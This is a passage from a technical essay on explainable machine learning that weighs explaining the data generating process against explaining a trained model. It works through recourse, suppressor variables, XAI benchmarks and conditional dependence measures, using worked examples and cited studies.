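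These findings could support either order. An analyst who has already seen what the data contain has something definite to compare the model's explanation with. One of Kaur's participants complained of lacking this: "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me". On the other hand, the analyst may then want to see the pre hoc ranking confirmed. The participant with the test of means had looked at the data independently, and doing so only made the corrupted ages more convincing.

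None of these experiments compared people who saw an explanation of the data first with people who saw an explanation of the model first, and there appears to be no other study that did. Kaur and colleagues' set-up could test this with a small change. Researchers would randomly assign which explanation each participant sees first and count how many planted faults they find. Some of the faults should be in both the data and the model, because those are the ones where agreement between the two explanations misleads people.

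### Settling the question before looking at the data

The closest thing to research on which explanation should come first is work on preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before an analysis. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argue that people who build predictive models should adopt it, because they worry about choices researchers make after seeing results. In an earlier study of how often people share a social media post, predicting whether a post would get at least ten shares was close to 100% accurate, because hardly any posts do. Predicting the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both may publish only the more impressive result.

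Under their protocol, the researcher fills in two forms. Before training, they write down the question, the target, the features, any changes to the data and the measure of success. Before testing, they describe the finished model and any departures from the plan.

Hofman and colleagues let researchers look at missing values and the range of each feature before they fill in the first form. Researchers can examine correlations between features and outcomes only afterwards. A pre hoc explanation consists of such relations, so under this protocol it can still come before the model, but only after researchers have chosen the target and features. The bank, for example, would have to decide whether being three months late counts as default before finding out which definition its features predict best.

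They tried the protocol with six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with twelve possible targets. Beforehand, the students received the data with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could study every column but not how the features related to the outcomes. Several had to be reminded to commit to a plan. One kept to the planned method for filling in missing values despite coming to prefer another. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test, three described steps that would have reused the test data. The study had no comparison group and didn't examine the order of explanations. It suggests that the protocol makes researchers think about their choices, but not that it makes their results more reliable.

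An analyst who uses a pre hoc explanation to choose features should also calculate it on the training rows only, because otherwise the test rows help to shape the model. Suppose a table has 100 rows, and its yes-or-no target and 1,000 features are all coin flips. The best feature will match the target in about 66 rows, but on new rows it would be right only half the time. The wine, clothing and scripture experiments used the test rows for both explanations, which is fine for comparing explanations of a finished model but not for choosing features.

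### What comes first depends on the purpose

Freiesleben and König would decide what an explanation is for before explaining either the data generating process or the model, because an explanation that is good for one purpose may be useless for another. In their example, a refused applicant can't become younger, so advice on how to get accepted shouldn't mention her age. But if the model refused her because of her age, she needs to know that, since she may have grounds to contest the decision. König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, argues that nobody can define interpretability in general, because the word covers several incompatible goals.

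Ghidini agrees that statistics can't supply the purpose of an explanation. The purpose also determines how to test the explanation. A method for debugging should help developers find faults, while a method for learning about the data generating process should recover known properties of a simulated process.

Starting with the process is natural for scientific inference, because scientists want to understand the process. But a pre hoc explanation is weaker support for a scientific claim than it may seem. Oh and Jin want outside support for any hypothesis that comes from a model, and a measure of association computed from the model's training table doesn't provide it. In their x-ray example, posture would be associated with disease in both the data and the predictions, even if it had nothing to do with how the disease works.

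In debugging, the order depends on how the developer found the problem. A developer preparing a new table should look at the data first. When following up a complaint about one refusal, it makes more sense to start with the model, find that the branch drove the prediction, and then check the records to see why.

Someone who contests a decision, like the customer of the careless branch, needs the explanation of the model first. The process matters to her afterwards, because the bank may reply that the branch's customers do default more often, and she would then have to show that the records are wrong. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives a similar case. A model predicts a high risk of Covid for someone because of a spurious association with the person's country of origin, and the person is refused entry to an event. Advice to get vaccinated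 would be medically reasonable but would conceal the grounds for complaint.

### Advice that improves the real outcome

The best case for explaining the process first concerns recourse, which is advice to applicants about what to do next. König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's prediction, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. For example, if a hospital uses a model to decide which visitors must show a Covid test, a visitor who takes cough drops may get a lower predicted risk but is just as infectious as before.

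They find that two common methods can make this kind of recommendation. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the features that would reverse the decision. Causal recourse also accounts for how the features affect one another. Both methods are designed to change the prediction, without taking into account whether the target changes too.

Improvement-focused causal recourse aims at the target instead. The analyst needs a causal model in which the target is one of the variables. For each possible action, the analyst uses the causal model to estimate the probability that the person would have the desired outcome after taking it,

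γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after action a, given what is known about the person)

and then recommends the cheapest action for which γ is high enough, say 0.95. Changing a mere symptom can't affect the target, so the method only ever recommends changing causes. If the analyst knows which variables cause which but not the exact equations, γ becomes an average over people who share the features that the action leaves alone.

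Improvement would be little comfort to applicants if the model then refused them anyway. König and colleagues prove a minimum acceptance rate, provided that the model's scores are on average right about people who have followed the advice. Suppose the model accepts everyone whose score is above t, and let η be the share it accepts. Accepted people have scores of at most 1 and refused people of at most t, so the average score γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

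η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% are accepted. This is less reassuring in the case of a bank, which would hardly lend to people with a 51% chance of repaying. If the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment (t = 0.9), the guaranteed acceptance rate drops to 50%.

They tested the three methods on four datasets that were wholly or partly simulated, so that they knew what each action would achieve. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from causes of that skill, such as a university degree, and signs of it, such as the number of changes (commits) someone has made to projects on the website GitHub. The recommendations from counterfactual explanations and causal recourse were always to polish the GitHub profile, and almost none of the applicants who followed them became qualified. The recommendations from the improvement-focused method were to get a degree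 or gain experience, which took more effort but worked.

All three methods got people accepted by the original model at the promised rates. Other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, were unlikely to accept people who had followed the advice from the first two methods, but they accepted people who had followed the improvement-focused advice almost as often as the original model did.

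Advice of the cough-drop kind can also stop working when many people follow it. Suppose that 50 of 100 programmers are skilled, and that 40 of the skilled but only 10 of the unskilled have many commits. A model that uses only commits predicts an 80% chance of being skilled for programmers with many commits and 20% for the rest. The employer accepts anyone above 50%. If the 50 rejected applicants all add commits, the employer accepts them too, although 40 of them are unskilled. When the employer retrains the model, it predicts 50% for everybody, because everybody now has many commits, and the employer accepts nobody.

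*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies advice that changes the data for the next model. Improvement-focused advice can remain valid under a broad range of data generating processes, but advice from the two older methods may not. The paper advises organisations against relying on those two methods.

None of this supports the pre hoc explanations that analysts can calculate today. Before anyone acts, the 1-norm measure between commits and skill is 0.6 out of a possible 1. An applicant who took a ranking of such measures as advice would add commits, as they would if they followed the counterfactual explanation. To give good advice, the employer has to explain the data generating process in the wide sense, including which features cause skill and which are only signs of it.

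König and colleagues assumed in their experiments that this causal knowledge was correct. They admit that it is rarely available, and that it is hard to check whether some unrecorded variable affects both a feature and the target. In hiring, it may not be clear what the target is. A bank without such knowledge can still tell an applicant what would change its model's decision, but it has no basis for saying what would help her repay.

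## Whether an explanation of the process is the ground truth for an explanation of the model

If permutation importance ranks income first and Shapley values rank missed payments first, the bank has no answer key to show which ranking is right. The DGP might provide one, since income has some true association with default whether or not anybody trains a model. Ghidini mentions this idea in one sentence, citing Molnar and colleagues, but doesn't spell out the argument. It probably goes like this:

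1. An explanation of a model can only be right or wrong if there is a standard to check it against.
2. The DGP has well-defined properties, which can serve as that standard.
3. An accurate model reproduces those properties.
4. A correct explanation of an accurate model therefore matches the explanation of the DGP.

The first two steps resemble Ghidini's case for defining explanations precisely enough to check them on simulated data.

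The third step is the weak one. A model is accurate if its predictions are close to the targets for cases like those in the data. Accuracy therefore restricts what the model predicts for such cases, but not which columns it uses to make those predictions.

Whether this matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. The data generating process is the right standard for an economist who wants to learn about house prices from a partial dependence curve. Molnar and colleagues' treatment of such curves as estimates supports this use.

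An auditor who calculates the same kind of curve to find out how the bank's model treats applicants can reach a correct conclusion even if the model is wrong about borrowers. The work of Molnar and colleagues doesn't make the data-generating process the standard for this conclusion. The process could be the standard only if every accurate model had to work in the same way, and two small examples show that accurate models can work differently.

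### Two copies of one feature

Suppose two computer systems at the bank both record missed payments, so the table has two identical columns. One model uses only the first column, another uses only the second, and they make the same prediction for every borrower. Because the columns are identical, any measure of their association with the true targets, or with either model's predictions, gives both the same value.

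For example, let the features x₁ and x₂ and the target all equal the same standard normal variable. The table shows the permutation importance of each feature, measured by squared error, in three models that predict the target without error.

| Model | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| Returns x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Returns the average of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

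There is one process here, but there are three different explanations of models, all of them true. The difference matters in practice because, if the second system breaks down and records zero for everyone, the first model works as before, while the second returns zero for every borrower.

Methods that keep the correlation between features give the same explanation for all three models. When x₂ is known, only one value of x₁ is plausible, and vice versa, so replacing either feature with a plausible value changes nothing and both get an importance of zero. Observational Shapley values split the credit equally, as in the example of Janzing and colleagues. These results suit someone studying the process, where the columns are interchangeable, but they don't help an engineer who has to decide which system needs a backup.

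Exact copies are easy to spot, but features that can substitute for each other are common in real data and have misled researchers. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) discusses a set of pictures in which the background always indicated whether the animal was a dog or a bird. The set's creators found that a model could classify the pictures from the background alone, and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same pictures and found that it was also highly accurate when it saw only the animal. The perfect association between background and label in the data didn't establish what the model relied on.

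### A feature that only cancels noise

In the second example, the process gives the wrong answer about the model even though only one model is best. Let the target y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the features be

x₁ = y + noise

x₂ = noise

where the noise is standard normal and independent of y. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which returns y exactly. Without x₂, the best an analyst can do is predict 1 when x₁ is positive and −1 otherwise, which is right 84% of the time. So x₂ is a suppressor variable, which the model needs only to remove the noise from x₁.

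The next table also includes x₃, a column of random numbers that the model ignores. The first two rows contain the 1-norm measure from the Xi method.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the target | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Association with the prediction | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The pre hoc and post hoc Xi values agree perfectly because the predictions equal the targets. But x₂, which the model needs, has the same Xi values as x₃, which it never uses. Agreement between pre hoc and post hoc values therefore doesn't show which features a model uses.

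Suppressors can arise in practice. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women and raises the level of some substance in the blood. Suppose the normal level is 10 in women and 13 in men, and the disease adds 3. A reading of 13 then indicates disease in a woman but is normal in a man. A good model therefore needs the patient's sex as an input, even though sex by itself carries no information about the disease.

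It is debatable whether such a model "uses" sex. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that in a case like x₁ − x₂, the output is statistically independent of x₂, and that intervening on x₂ wouldn't change it. That is true if somebody changes the noise itself, because x₁ then changes by the same amount and the two changes cancel, but changing only the entry in the x₂ column does change the output. In the medical example, if a clerk records a sick woman as a man, the model predicts that she is healthy. For an auditor of the software, that is a good reason to say that the model uses sex.

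### Whether highlighting a suppressor is a mistake

Haufe, Wilming and several colleagues in Berlin have argued for years that an explanation should not highlight suppressors. They call their criterion the statistical association property. A method has it if a feature that the method marks as important is always statistically associated with the target:

feature j is important ⇒ X_j and Y are not independent

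The implication holds in only one direction, because a model may ignore features that are associated with the target. The criterion is therefore weaker than the fourth step of the argument. The process limits what an explanation may highlight, but the explanation doesn't have to match the process.

The criterion is based on how people use explanations. A doctor who sees that sex was important for a diagnosis may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. Another doctor, who knows that it isn't, may reject a model that works well. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of that attribute from another feature. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method which can't distinguish these cases is of little use for checking models, making discoveries or choosing what to change in the world.

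Most popular methods fail the criterion. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a version of the example in which each feature has its own noise and the two noises have a correlation c. The noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁ and the noise in x₂ has standard deviation s₂. The best linear model has the weights

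w₁ = α and w₂ = −α c s₁/s₂

where α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The permutation importance of the suppressor, again measured by squared error, is

2α²c²s₁²

which is above zero whenever the noises are correlated. In one of their settings, c is 0.8 and the variances of the noises are 0.8 and 0.5. The weights are then 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, so anyone who reads the weights as importance would rank the suppressor first. Permutation importance gives 1.91 to x₁ and 0.51 to x₂. The suppressor deserves some credit for the predictions, since adding it raises the best possible accuracy from 87% to 97%.

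Ordinary partial dependence, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), counterfactual explanations and both kinds of Shapley value also involve the suppressor. Conditional partial dependence passes because it gives a flat line for x₂. Pattern also passes. It calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is similar to the post hoc half of the Xi method.

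One can accept these formulas and still reject the conclusion. The model puts a weight of −0.71 on x₂, and its predictions get worse when somebody shuffles that column, so a method that reports this describes the model correctly. Freiesleben and König argue that explanation methods that developers can trick into giving misleading results "do nothing wrong; they describe the formal aspects they describe", and that the difficulty is in interpreting them. They don't discuss suppressors, but the same defence can be made here, because the doctor mistakes a statement about the model for a statement about the disease.

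The Berlin group accepts part of this. Wilming and colleagues (2021) grant that knowing what influences a model may help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to delete the columns that a model doesn't use. A method with the statistical association property would serve that developer badly. In the x₁ − x₂ example, it gives x₂ no importance, but deleting that column would reduce the accuracy from 100% to 84%.

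The criterion also has a problem as a standard for explanations of the process. The bank's two currency columns identify the riskiest loans only in combination, so an explanation that highlighted them would violate the criterion even though both are informative about default. The 2021 paper acknowledges a similar difficulty with images, where the relevant information may lie in how pixels depend on one another rather than in any single pixel. Whether a highlighted feature is a "false positive", to use the term from the title of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), therefore depends on the question the explanation is supposed to answer.

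The group is more convincing when it says that a model's weights can't be interpreted without the data. Suppose x₁ is a household's income, x₂ is its spending, the two are independent, and the target is the household's savings. The best model is again x₁ − x₂, but now x₂ is informative on its own, because households that spend more save less. In both cases, raising x₂ by one lowers the output by one. Only knowledge of the process reveals whether the model is removing noise or subtracting spending. This is equally true of models that are interpretable by design. An explanation of the process can therefore help someone understand why a model has a certain weight, but it isn't the standard for judging whether the weight was reported correctly.

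### A benchmark with 64 pixels

The 2021 paper tested common methods on artificial 8 × 8 pixel images in which the researchers knew which pixels were associated with the label. The signal, which depended on the label, appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varied independently of the label, appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner didn't help predict the label on its own, but a model could use it to reduce the distractor's effect in the upper left. All pixels also had some correlated random noise.

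The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. With no signal, the classifiers were right half the time on new images, and with the strongest signal they were almost always right. The researchers then scored each explanation by how well it separated the signal pixels from the others. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every signal pixel ranked above every non-signal pixel.

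LIME and two permutation methods never scored far above 0.6, however strong the signal. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to its inputs, had moderate scores. Pattern and three related methods scored close to 1 with the strongest signal. Permutation importance and LRP gave the lower left corner, which contained pure signal, much less importance than the upper right corner, which contained no signal.

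That last result makes sense as an explanation of the classifier, which may need the distractor pixels more than a few extra signal pixels, though it looks absurd as an explanation of the images. The scoring counts any importance in the right half of the image as an error, even when it correctly describes the classifier.

The paper also notes that for these data, the covariance between each pixel and the true label is enough for an optimal score. An analyst could therefore get that score without looking at the classifier, or even training one. That is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test explanations of the process, but if it is meant to test explanations of a model, its scores can't show whether a method has found out anything about the model.

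Because a classifier might not use every signal pixel, the paper's second score looks mainly at whether the pixels with the highest importance are signal pixels, and hardly penalises a method for missing some. This score gave a similar ranking of the methods. The paper also suggests combining the two kinds of explanation by keeping only features that are both associated with the target and important to the model. This would protect the doctor from misreading the role of sex, but it would also hide the feature that the clerk must get right.

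Many researchers instead test an explanation by removing its highest-ranked features and checking whether the model gets worse. Haufe and colleagues object that removing a suppressor also makes the model worse, so methods can score well on these tests by highlighting suppressors. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues would count this as a success, because they define the correct answer by what happens to the output when part of an image is missing. The two kinds of benchmark can give one explanation opposite marks because one checks whether the highlighted features are related to the target in the data, while the other checks whether they affect the model's output.

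### Benchmarks with a second right answer

Freiesleben and König complain that XAI researchers copied benchmarks from the rest of machine learning, where the correct labels are known, without having comparable correct answers for explanations. Researchers then pick a mathematical property, design a method to do well on it, and compare that method with ones designed for something else. Freiesleben and König call the resulting benchmarks "advertisement space". They think the honest alternatives are to give up benchmarks or to derive the correct answer from the purpose of the explanation.

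Even with artificial data, where the researchers who wrote the process know which features determine the label, a trained model may have found another way to get the labels right. Faber and colleagues made this a central issue for graph neural networks, which are models for data made up of nodes and links, such as molecules, in their 2021 paper *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) takes up these pitfalls. If several features of a graph are each enough to determine its label, a network may rely on one that isn't in the ground-truth explanation. Even when only one is enough, a poorly trained network may rely on something else. And some ground-truth explanations are so easy that picking nodes or links at random can recover them.

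A popular test uses graphs that contain a "house", a square with a triangle on top. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the house leads to the right prediction in nearly all cases, but so does the square or the triangle alone. The paper therefore recommends using the smallest pattern that is sufficient for the particular network as the ground truth, which means the process alone no longer supplies it.

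Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second rule for the labels in three of four artificial datasets. In one of them, the label is 1 if a random graph has a 3 × 3 grid attached and 0 otherwise. But attaching a grid also adds links. The average number of links per node was at most 1.93 in graphs without a grid and at least 2.20 in graphs with one, so a network can get every label right by counting links, without detecting a grid.

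They trained three types of network, all of which classified every test graph correctly. They then explained the predictions with class activation mapping, which scores each node by its contribution to the output, and compared the scores with two answer keys, one made up of the nodes in the grid and the other of the nodes with more than three links, which push the average up. Agreement scores again run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

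| Network | Match with the grid | Match with well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Graph convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.73 |

A benchmark with only the official answer would give the explanation of the echo state network a score of just 0.81. But the explanation matches the other answer perfectly, which suggests that it was right and that the network had learned to count links. This case is like the two-column example, except that nobody planted the alternative on purpose.

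The evidence is somewhat circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues infer what each network learned from the methods whose reliability is in question. Another method, integrated gradients, matched the well-connected nodes better than it matched the grid for all three networks. They suspect that this method favours nodes with many links when the nodes carry no other information. If so, its perfect score for the echo state network proves little. But the link counts alone are enough to show that a second rule exists.

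### Making a model rely on a known feature

The third step of the argument holds if the process leaves an accurate model nothing else to rely on. Zhou and colleagues create such a situation by altering real data. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the species no longer predicted the label. Then they changed the images with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. No model can beat chance on this data in the long run without detecting the change.

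They trained 100 models this way, and 70 of them classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. For these models, a good explanation should put nearly all its importance in the altered region. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its importance in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Explanations were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although a model can use either.

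The same approach works for text. In a set of beer reviews with random labels, the researchers changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when combining the words, predicted the label correctly more than 97% of the time. Some people read these weights as an explanation, but only 8.6% of the weight was on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

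This is much better evidence about explanations of models than a benchmark based only on associations, because an accurate model must use the altered region. But the model may also use other regions. If the change brightens part of a photograph, the model may compare that part with its surroundings to detect whether it is brighter than it should be. The surroundings would then be suppressors, because they have no association with the label but help the model use the part that does. So some of the 31% of importance that SHAP placed outside the altered region could be correct. That is harder to believe for the beer reviews, where a model only has to distinguish "the" from "a".

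The answer also becomes less definite when the original image carries some information about the label. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with labels that were more often correct for the birds. A model could then rely partly on the birds and partly on the watermark, so the researchers could only give a range of acceptable values, which widened as the birds became more informative. The process determines the explanation of the model only in the extreme case, which the researchers had to construct. They recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train one that has to use a known feature and check that the planned method finds it.

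### Explanations that fit neither the process nor the model

An explanation can also be wrong by both standards. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), including Haufe and Wilming, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

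The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well they separated cats from dogs, was 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks as in training but only 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both. An explanation faithful to either the process or the model should show some difference between the two versions.

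The researchers applied five explanation methods to the same test images with and without a watermark, and measured the importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. This relative importance was about twice the average with a watermark and about average without one, whichever data the network had been trained on. Whether a test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative during training accounted for only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from the networks, produced similar pictures.

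The watermark received the highest importance in the networks trained without watermarks. This may be correct, since an unfamiliar object can affect a network that hasn't learned to ignore it, and these networks' score did fall from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had a watermark. The researchers also used absolute values, so the watermark could receive similar importance in a network that treats it as evidence for a dog and in one that subtracts it to detect the animal better.

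These possibilities don't explain the results when the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for black instead of white. The pictures were the same and the retrained networks performed about as well as before. Yet for two of the methods, the watermarked area now had less importance with the watermark than without it. Some methods compare an image with one made up entirely of zeros, which is black in one code and white in the other. Part of the reversal may come from this change in the comparison image, but few users would expect an explanation to depend on how the software stores colours.

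In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues became well known for finding a photographer's watermark in an explanation of a network that recognised horses. Clark and colleagues don't deny that the watermark was more common in pictures of horses. But they argue that the explanation would probably have highlighted it even if it hadn't been, so the discovery depended on somebody going back to the photographs and counting how often the watermark appeared.

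## Whether the data generating process can be explained without a model

An analyst can count the watermarks in pictures of horses without a trained network, and Borgonovo and colleagues see the same advantage in pre hoc explanations generally. But strictly speaking, their estimator already contains a small model. To measure how strongly income is associated with default, the analyst calculates the default rate in each income band, and anyone could use that list of rates to predict default. A decision tree that split borrowers only by income would store the same kind of list.

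Having only one feature makes this small model easy to read, but it also leads to two opposite errors.

### Two coins

If the target is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they land the same, it is the exclusive-or of the two coins. The bank's two currency columns were a noisy version of this function.

The target is 1 when the two coins land differently, which happens half the time. If the first coin lands heads, the target is 1 when the second lands tails, which also happens half the time. The same holds if the first lands tails, with the second coin's sides swapped. The separation is therefore |1/2 − 1/2| + |1/2 − 1/2| = 0 in both cases, and the first coin's measure is 0. By symmetry, the second coin's measure is also 0. But the two coins together determine the target. For each of their four combinations, the separation is |1/2 − 0| + |1/2 − 1| = 1, so the pair's 1-norm measure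 is 1, the maximum for two equally common labels.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Panning for Gold* to argue against selecting features one at a time. Single measures can still mislead when features aren't perfectly balanced, as real features hardly ever are. If both coins land heads 60% of the time, each has a measure of 0.19, and an analyst would probably notice them. But the pair's measure is still almost exactly 1, so the single measures greatly understate how much the coins matter. If only the second coin is biased, the first coin's measure rises to 0.2 while the second's stays at 0, although the target depends on both in the same way.

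Measuring every pair of features would reveal that the target depends on the two coins. This is manageable for the 55 pairs in the wine table, but the clothing images have about 307,000 pairs of pixels and the religious texts about 34 million pairs of words. Even measuring every pair would miss a target that depended on whether three coins showed an odd number of heads, because the measure would be 0 for every coin and every pair.

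### A reminder letter

The opposite error is to attribute importance to a feature that plays no part. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the feature is highly correlated with one that does play a part.

In the bank example, a quarter of borrowers had missed a payment. Of these, 30% defaulted, compared with 6% of the rest, which gave missed payments a 1-norm measure of 0.18. Suppose the bank sends a reminder letter to 80% of the people who missed a payment and to nobody else, and the letters have no effect on defaults. The default rate is then 30% among people who got a letter and 7.5% among people who didn't, so the letter has a measure of 0.144, and an analyst who saw only these numbers might well advise the bank to stop sending letters.

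Geneticists sometimes defend one-at-a-time measures in such cases because correlated genetic variants usually lie close together on the genome, so even the wrong variant helps locate the right region. Candès and colleagues agree that this is useful, but object that the researcher has then discovered a region while still counting errors by variant, which makes the reported error rate misleading. The defence also depends on having a map of which variants are close together. There is no such map for the columns in a bank's data, and neither measure shows which column is the letter and which is the cause.

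### Sparse cells

In principle, measuring features in groups deals with both errors. This is easy with the coins, because two coins have only four combinations and 10,000 rows give about 2,500 for each.

Continuous features need much more data. A 25 × 25 grid has only 16 of the 10,000 rows in each cell, so two features unrelated to evenly split labels would jointly get a 1-norm estimate of about 0.2 by chance, compared with 0.04 for one such feature. Three such features would need 15,625 cells, which is more than the number of rows, and would get about 0.76 out of a maximum of 1. Wider cells would reduce these chance estimates but would also hide real differences.

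### Comparing each row with its nearest neighbour

A conditional measure shows how much a feature adds once the analyst knows some others. Borgonovo and colleagues mention this as a way to deal with correlated features, but leave it to future work. Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, had already extended Chatterjee's coefficient in this direction. For a yes-or-no target, their measure is

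T = 1 − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] / E[Var(Y | X)]

where X stands for the known features and Z for the new one. T is the share of the remaining variation in the target that Z accounts for. It is 0 if and only if Z adds nothing, and 1 if X and Z together determine the target.

This gives the right answer in both examples. The variance of the target is 1/4 given the first coin and 0 given both coins, so the second coin has a T of 1. Among people who missed a payment, 30% default with or without a letter, so the letter has a T of 0.

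To estimate T, the analyst finds, for each row, the row most similar to it in X and the row most similar in X and Z together. If Z matters, the second neighbour's target will usually be closer to the original row's target. The analyst doesn't have to divide the data into cells or choose any settings, and the estimate converges to T for any distribution in which X alone doesn't determine the target. Azadkia and Chatterjee tested the method on 1,000 rows of a continuous version of the coin example, in which the target is the fractional part of the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The estimate for the second number was within 0.07 of zero on its own in about 95% of simulations, and between 0.88 and 0.94 given the first number, when the correct value was 1.

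Even this calculation involves a predictor. Shi, Drton and Han (2021), in *On Azadkia-Chatterjee's conditional dependence coefficient*, point out that it amounts to nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts each target from the most similar case. Someone also has to decide how to measure similarity. If income is in euros and missed payments are a count, a difference of ten euros outweighs a difference of nine missed payments. Azadkia and Chatterjee recommend putting all features on a common scale first, which is sensible but still a choice.

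The analyst also needs assumptions to know how far to trust an estimate. Azadkia and Chatterjee believe that convergence can be arbitrarily slow without any. If similar cases have similar chances of each outcome, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of rows and d is the total number of features in X and Z. Halving the error then takes four times as many rows with two features, and about a thousand times as many with ten.

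Testing whether T is exactly zero is harder still. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) shows that no test for continuous features can keep its rate of false alarms below a chosen level in every possible case and still detect real dependence. Roughly, the difficulty is that no two borrowers have exactly the same income, so the analyst has to compare people with similar incomes and assume that the small differences don't matter. The data can't confirm this assumption. Shi and colleagues also show that tests based on the nearest-neighbour coefficient miss weak dependence that better tests could find, even when the analyst already knows how the target depends on X. They call for versions that use more neighbours as the data grow, but choosing how many would be another modelling decision.

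Azadkia and Chatterjee turned their measure into a way of choosing features. It starts with the feature that has the highest T, then repeatedly adds whichever feature contributes most given those already chosen. On records of 19,967 Polish companies, it kept 5 of 64 features. A random forest with those five predicted bankruptcy almost as well as one with all 64, with squared errors of 0.022 and 0.020. (They needed a model to find this out.)

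Their proof that the procedure finds enough features requires that, whenever the chosen set is incomplete, some single feature would improve it by a minimum amount. The coins break this condition, because at the start neither improves on nothing. Many interactions are less stubborn. With 1,000 features and 2,000 rows, the procedure usually recovered the three that mattered in

y = x₁x₂ + sin(x₁x₃)

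while methods based on linear models almost never did. A product spreads out more when one of its factors is large, so each feature leaves a trace of its own.

### Knockoffs

Candès and colleagues propose a different approach, in which the analyst creates a fake version of each feature, called a knockoff. The knockoffs are correlated with one another and with the other real features just as the originals are, but the analyst makes them without looking at the target. A useless feature is then as likely to score below its knockoff as above it.

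The analyst gives every feature and every knockoff an importance score, then subtracts each knockoff's score from its feature's score. Suppose 50 features score higher than their knockoffs by more than some margin, and 5 knockoffs score higher than their features by more than the same margin. A useless feature is equally likely to score above or below its knockoff, so about 5 of the 50 features, or 10%, are probably useless. Raising the margin makes the selection stricter. A slightly more cautious version of this count keeps the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen limit, however complicated the relation between features and target.

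The guarantee requires knowledge of the joint distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues admit that they "merely shift the burden of knowledge" from the target to the features. This is often worthwhile because more is known about the features. A bank has the features of far more applicants than have finished loans, and geneticists know much more about how variants occur together than about how they cause disease. In data on Crohn's disease, the method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. But the method still requires a model of the features, and the importance scores usually come from a fitted model of the target as well, such as a Lasso.

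Knockoffs also have a problem that comes from the definition of relevance, which counts a feature only if it adds information about the outcome that all the other features together lack. Suppose the bank records mortgage debt, other debt and total debt. Each can be worked out from the other two, so none counts as relevant, even if debt is the main reason people default. The same happens with two identical columns. If a clerk's rounding makes the total slightly inaccurate, the two separate debts become relevant and the total doesn't, although the rounding shouldn't affect whether debt matters to default.

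### The best possible prediction

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance without reference to any fitted model, and then fit several models to estimate it. A feature's importance is

ψ = V(f₀) − V(f₀ without the feature)

where f₀ is the best possible prediction function and V is a measure of how well a function predicts, such as accuracy or R² (the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for). Both terms are facts about the population, and would be the same if nobody had ever trained anything.

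The table compares this definition, using R², with the 1-norm measure.

| Feature or group | 1-norm measure | R² lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| One coin | 0 | 1 |
| Both coins | 1 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Reminder letter | 0.14 | 0 |
| Missed payments and letter | 0.18 | 0.10 |

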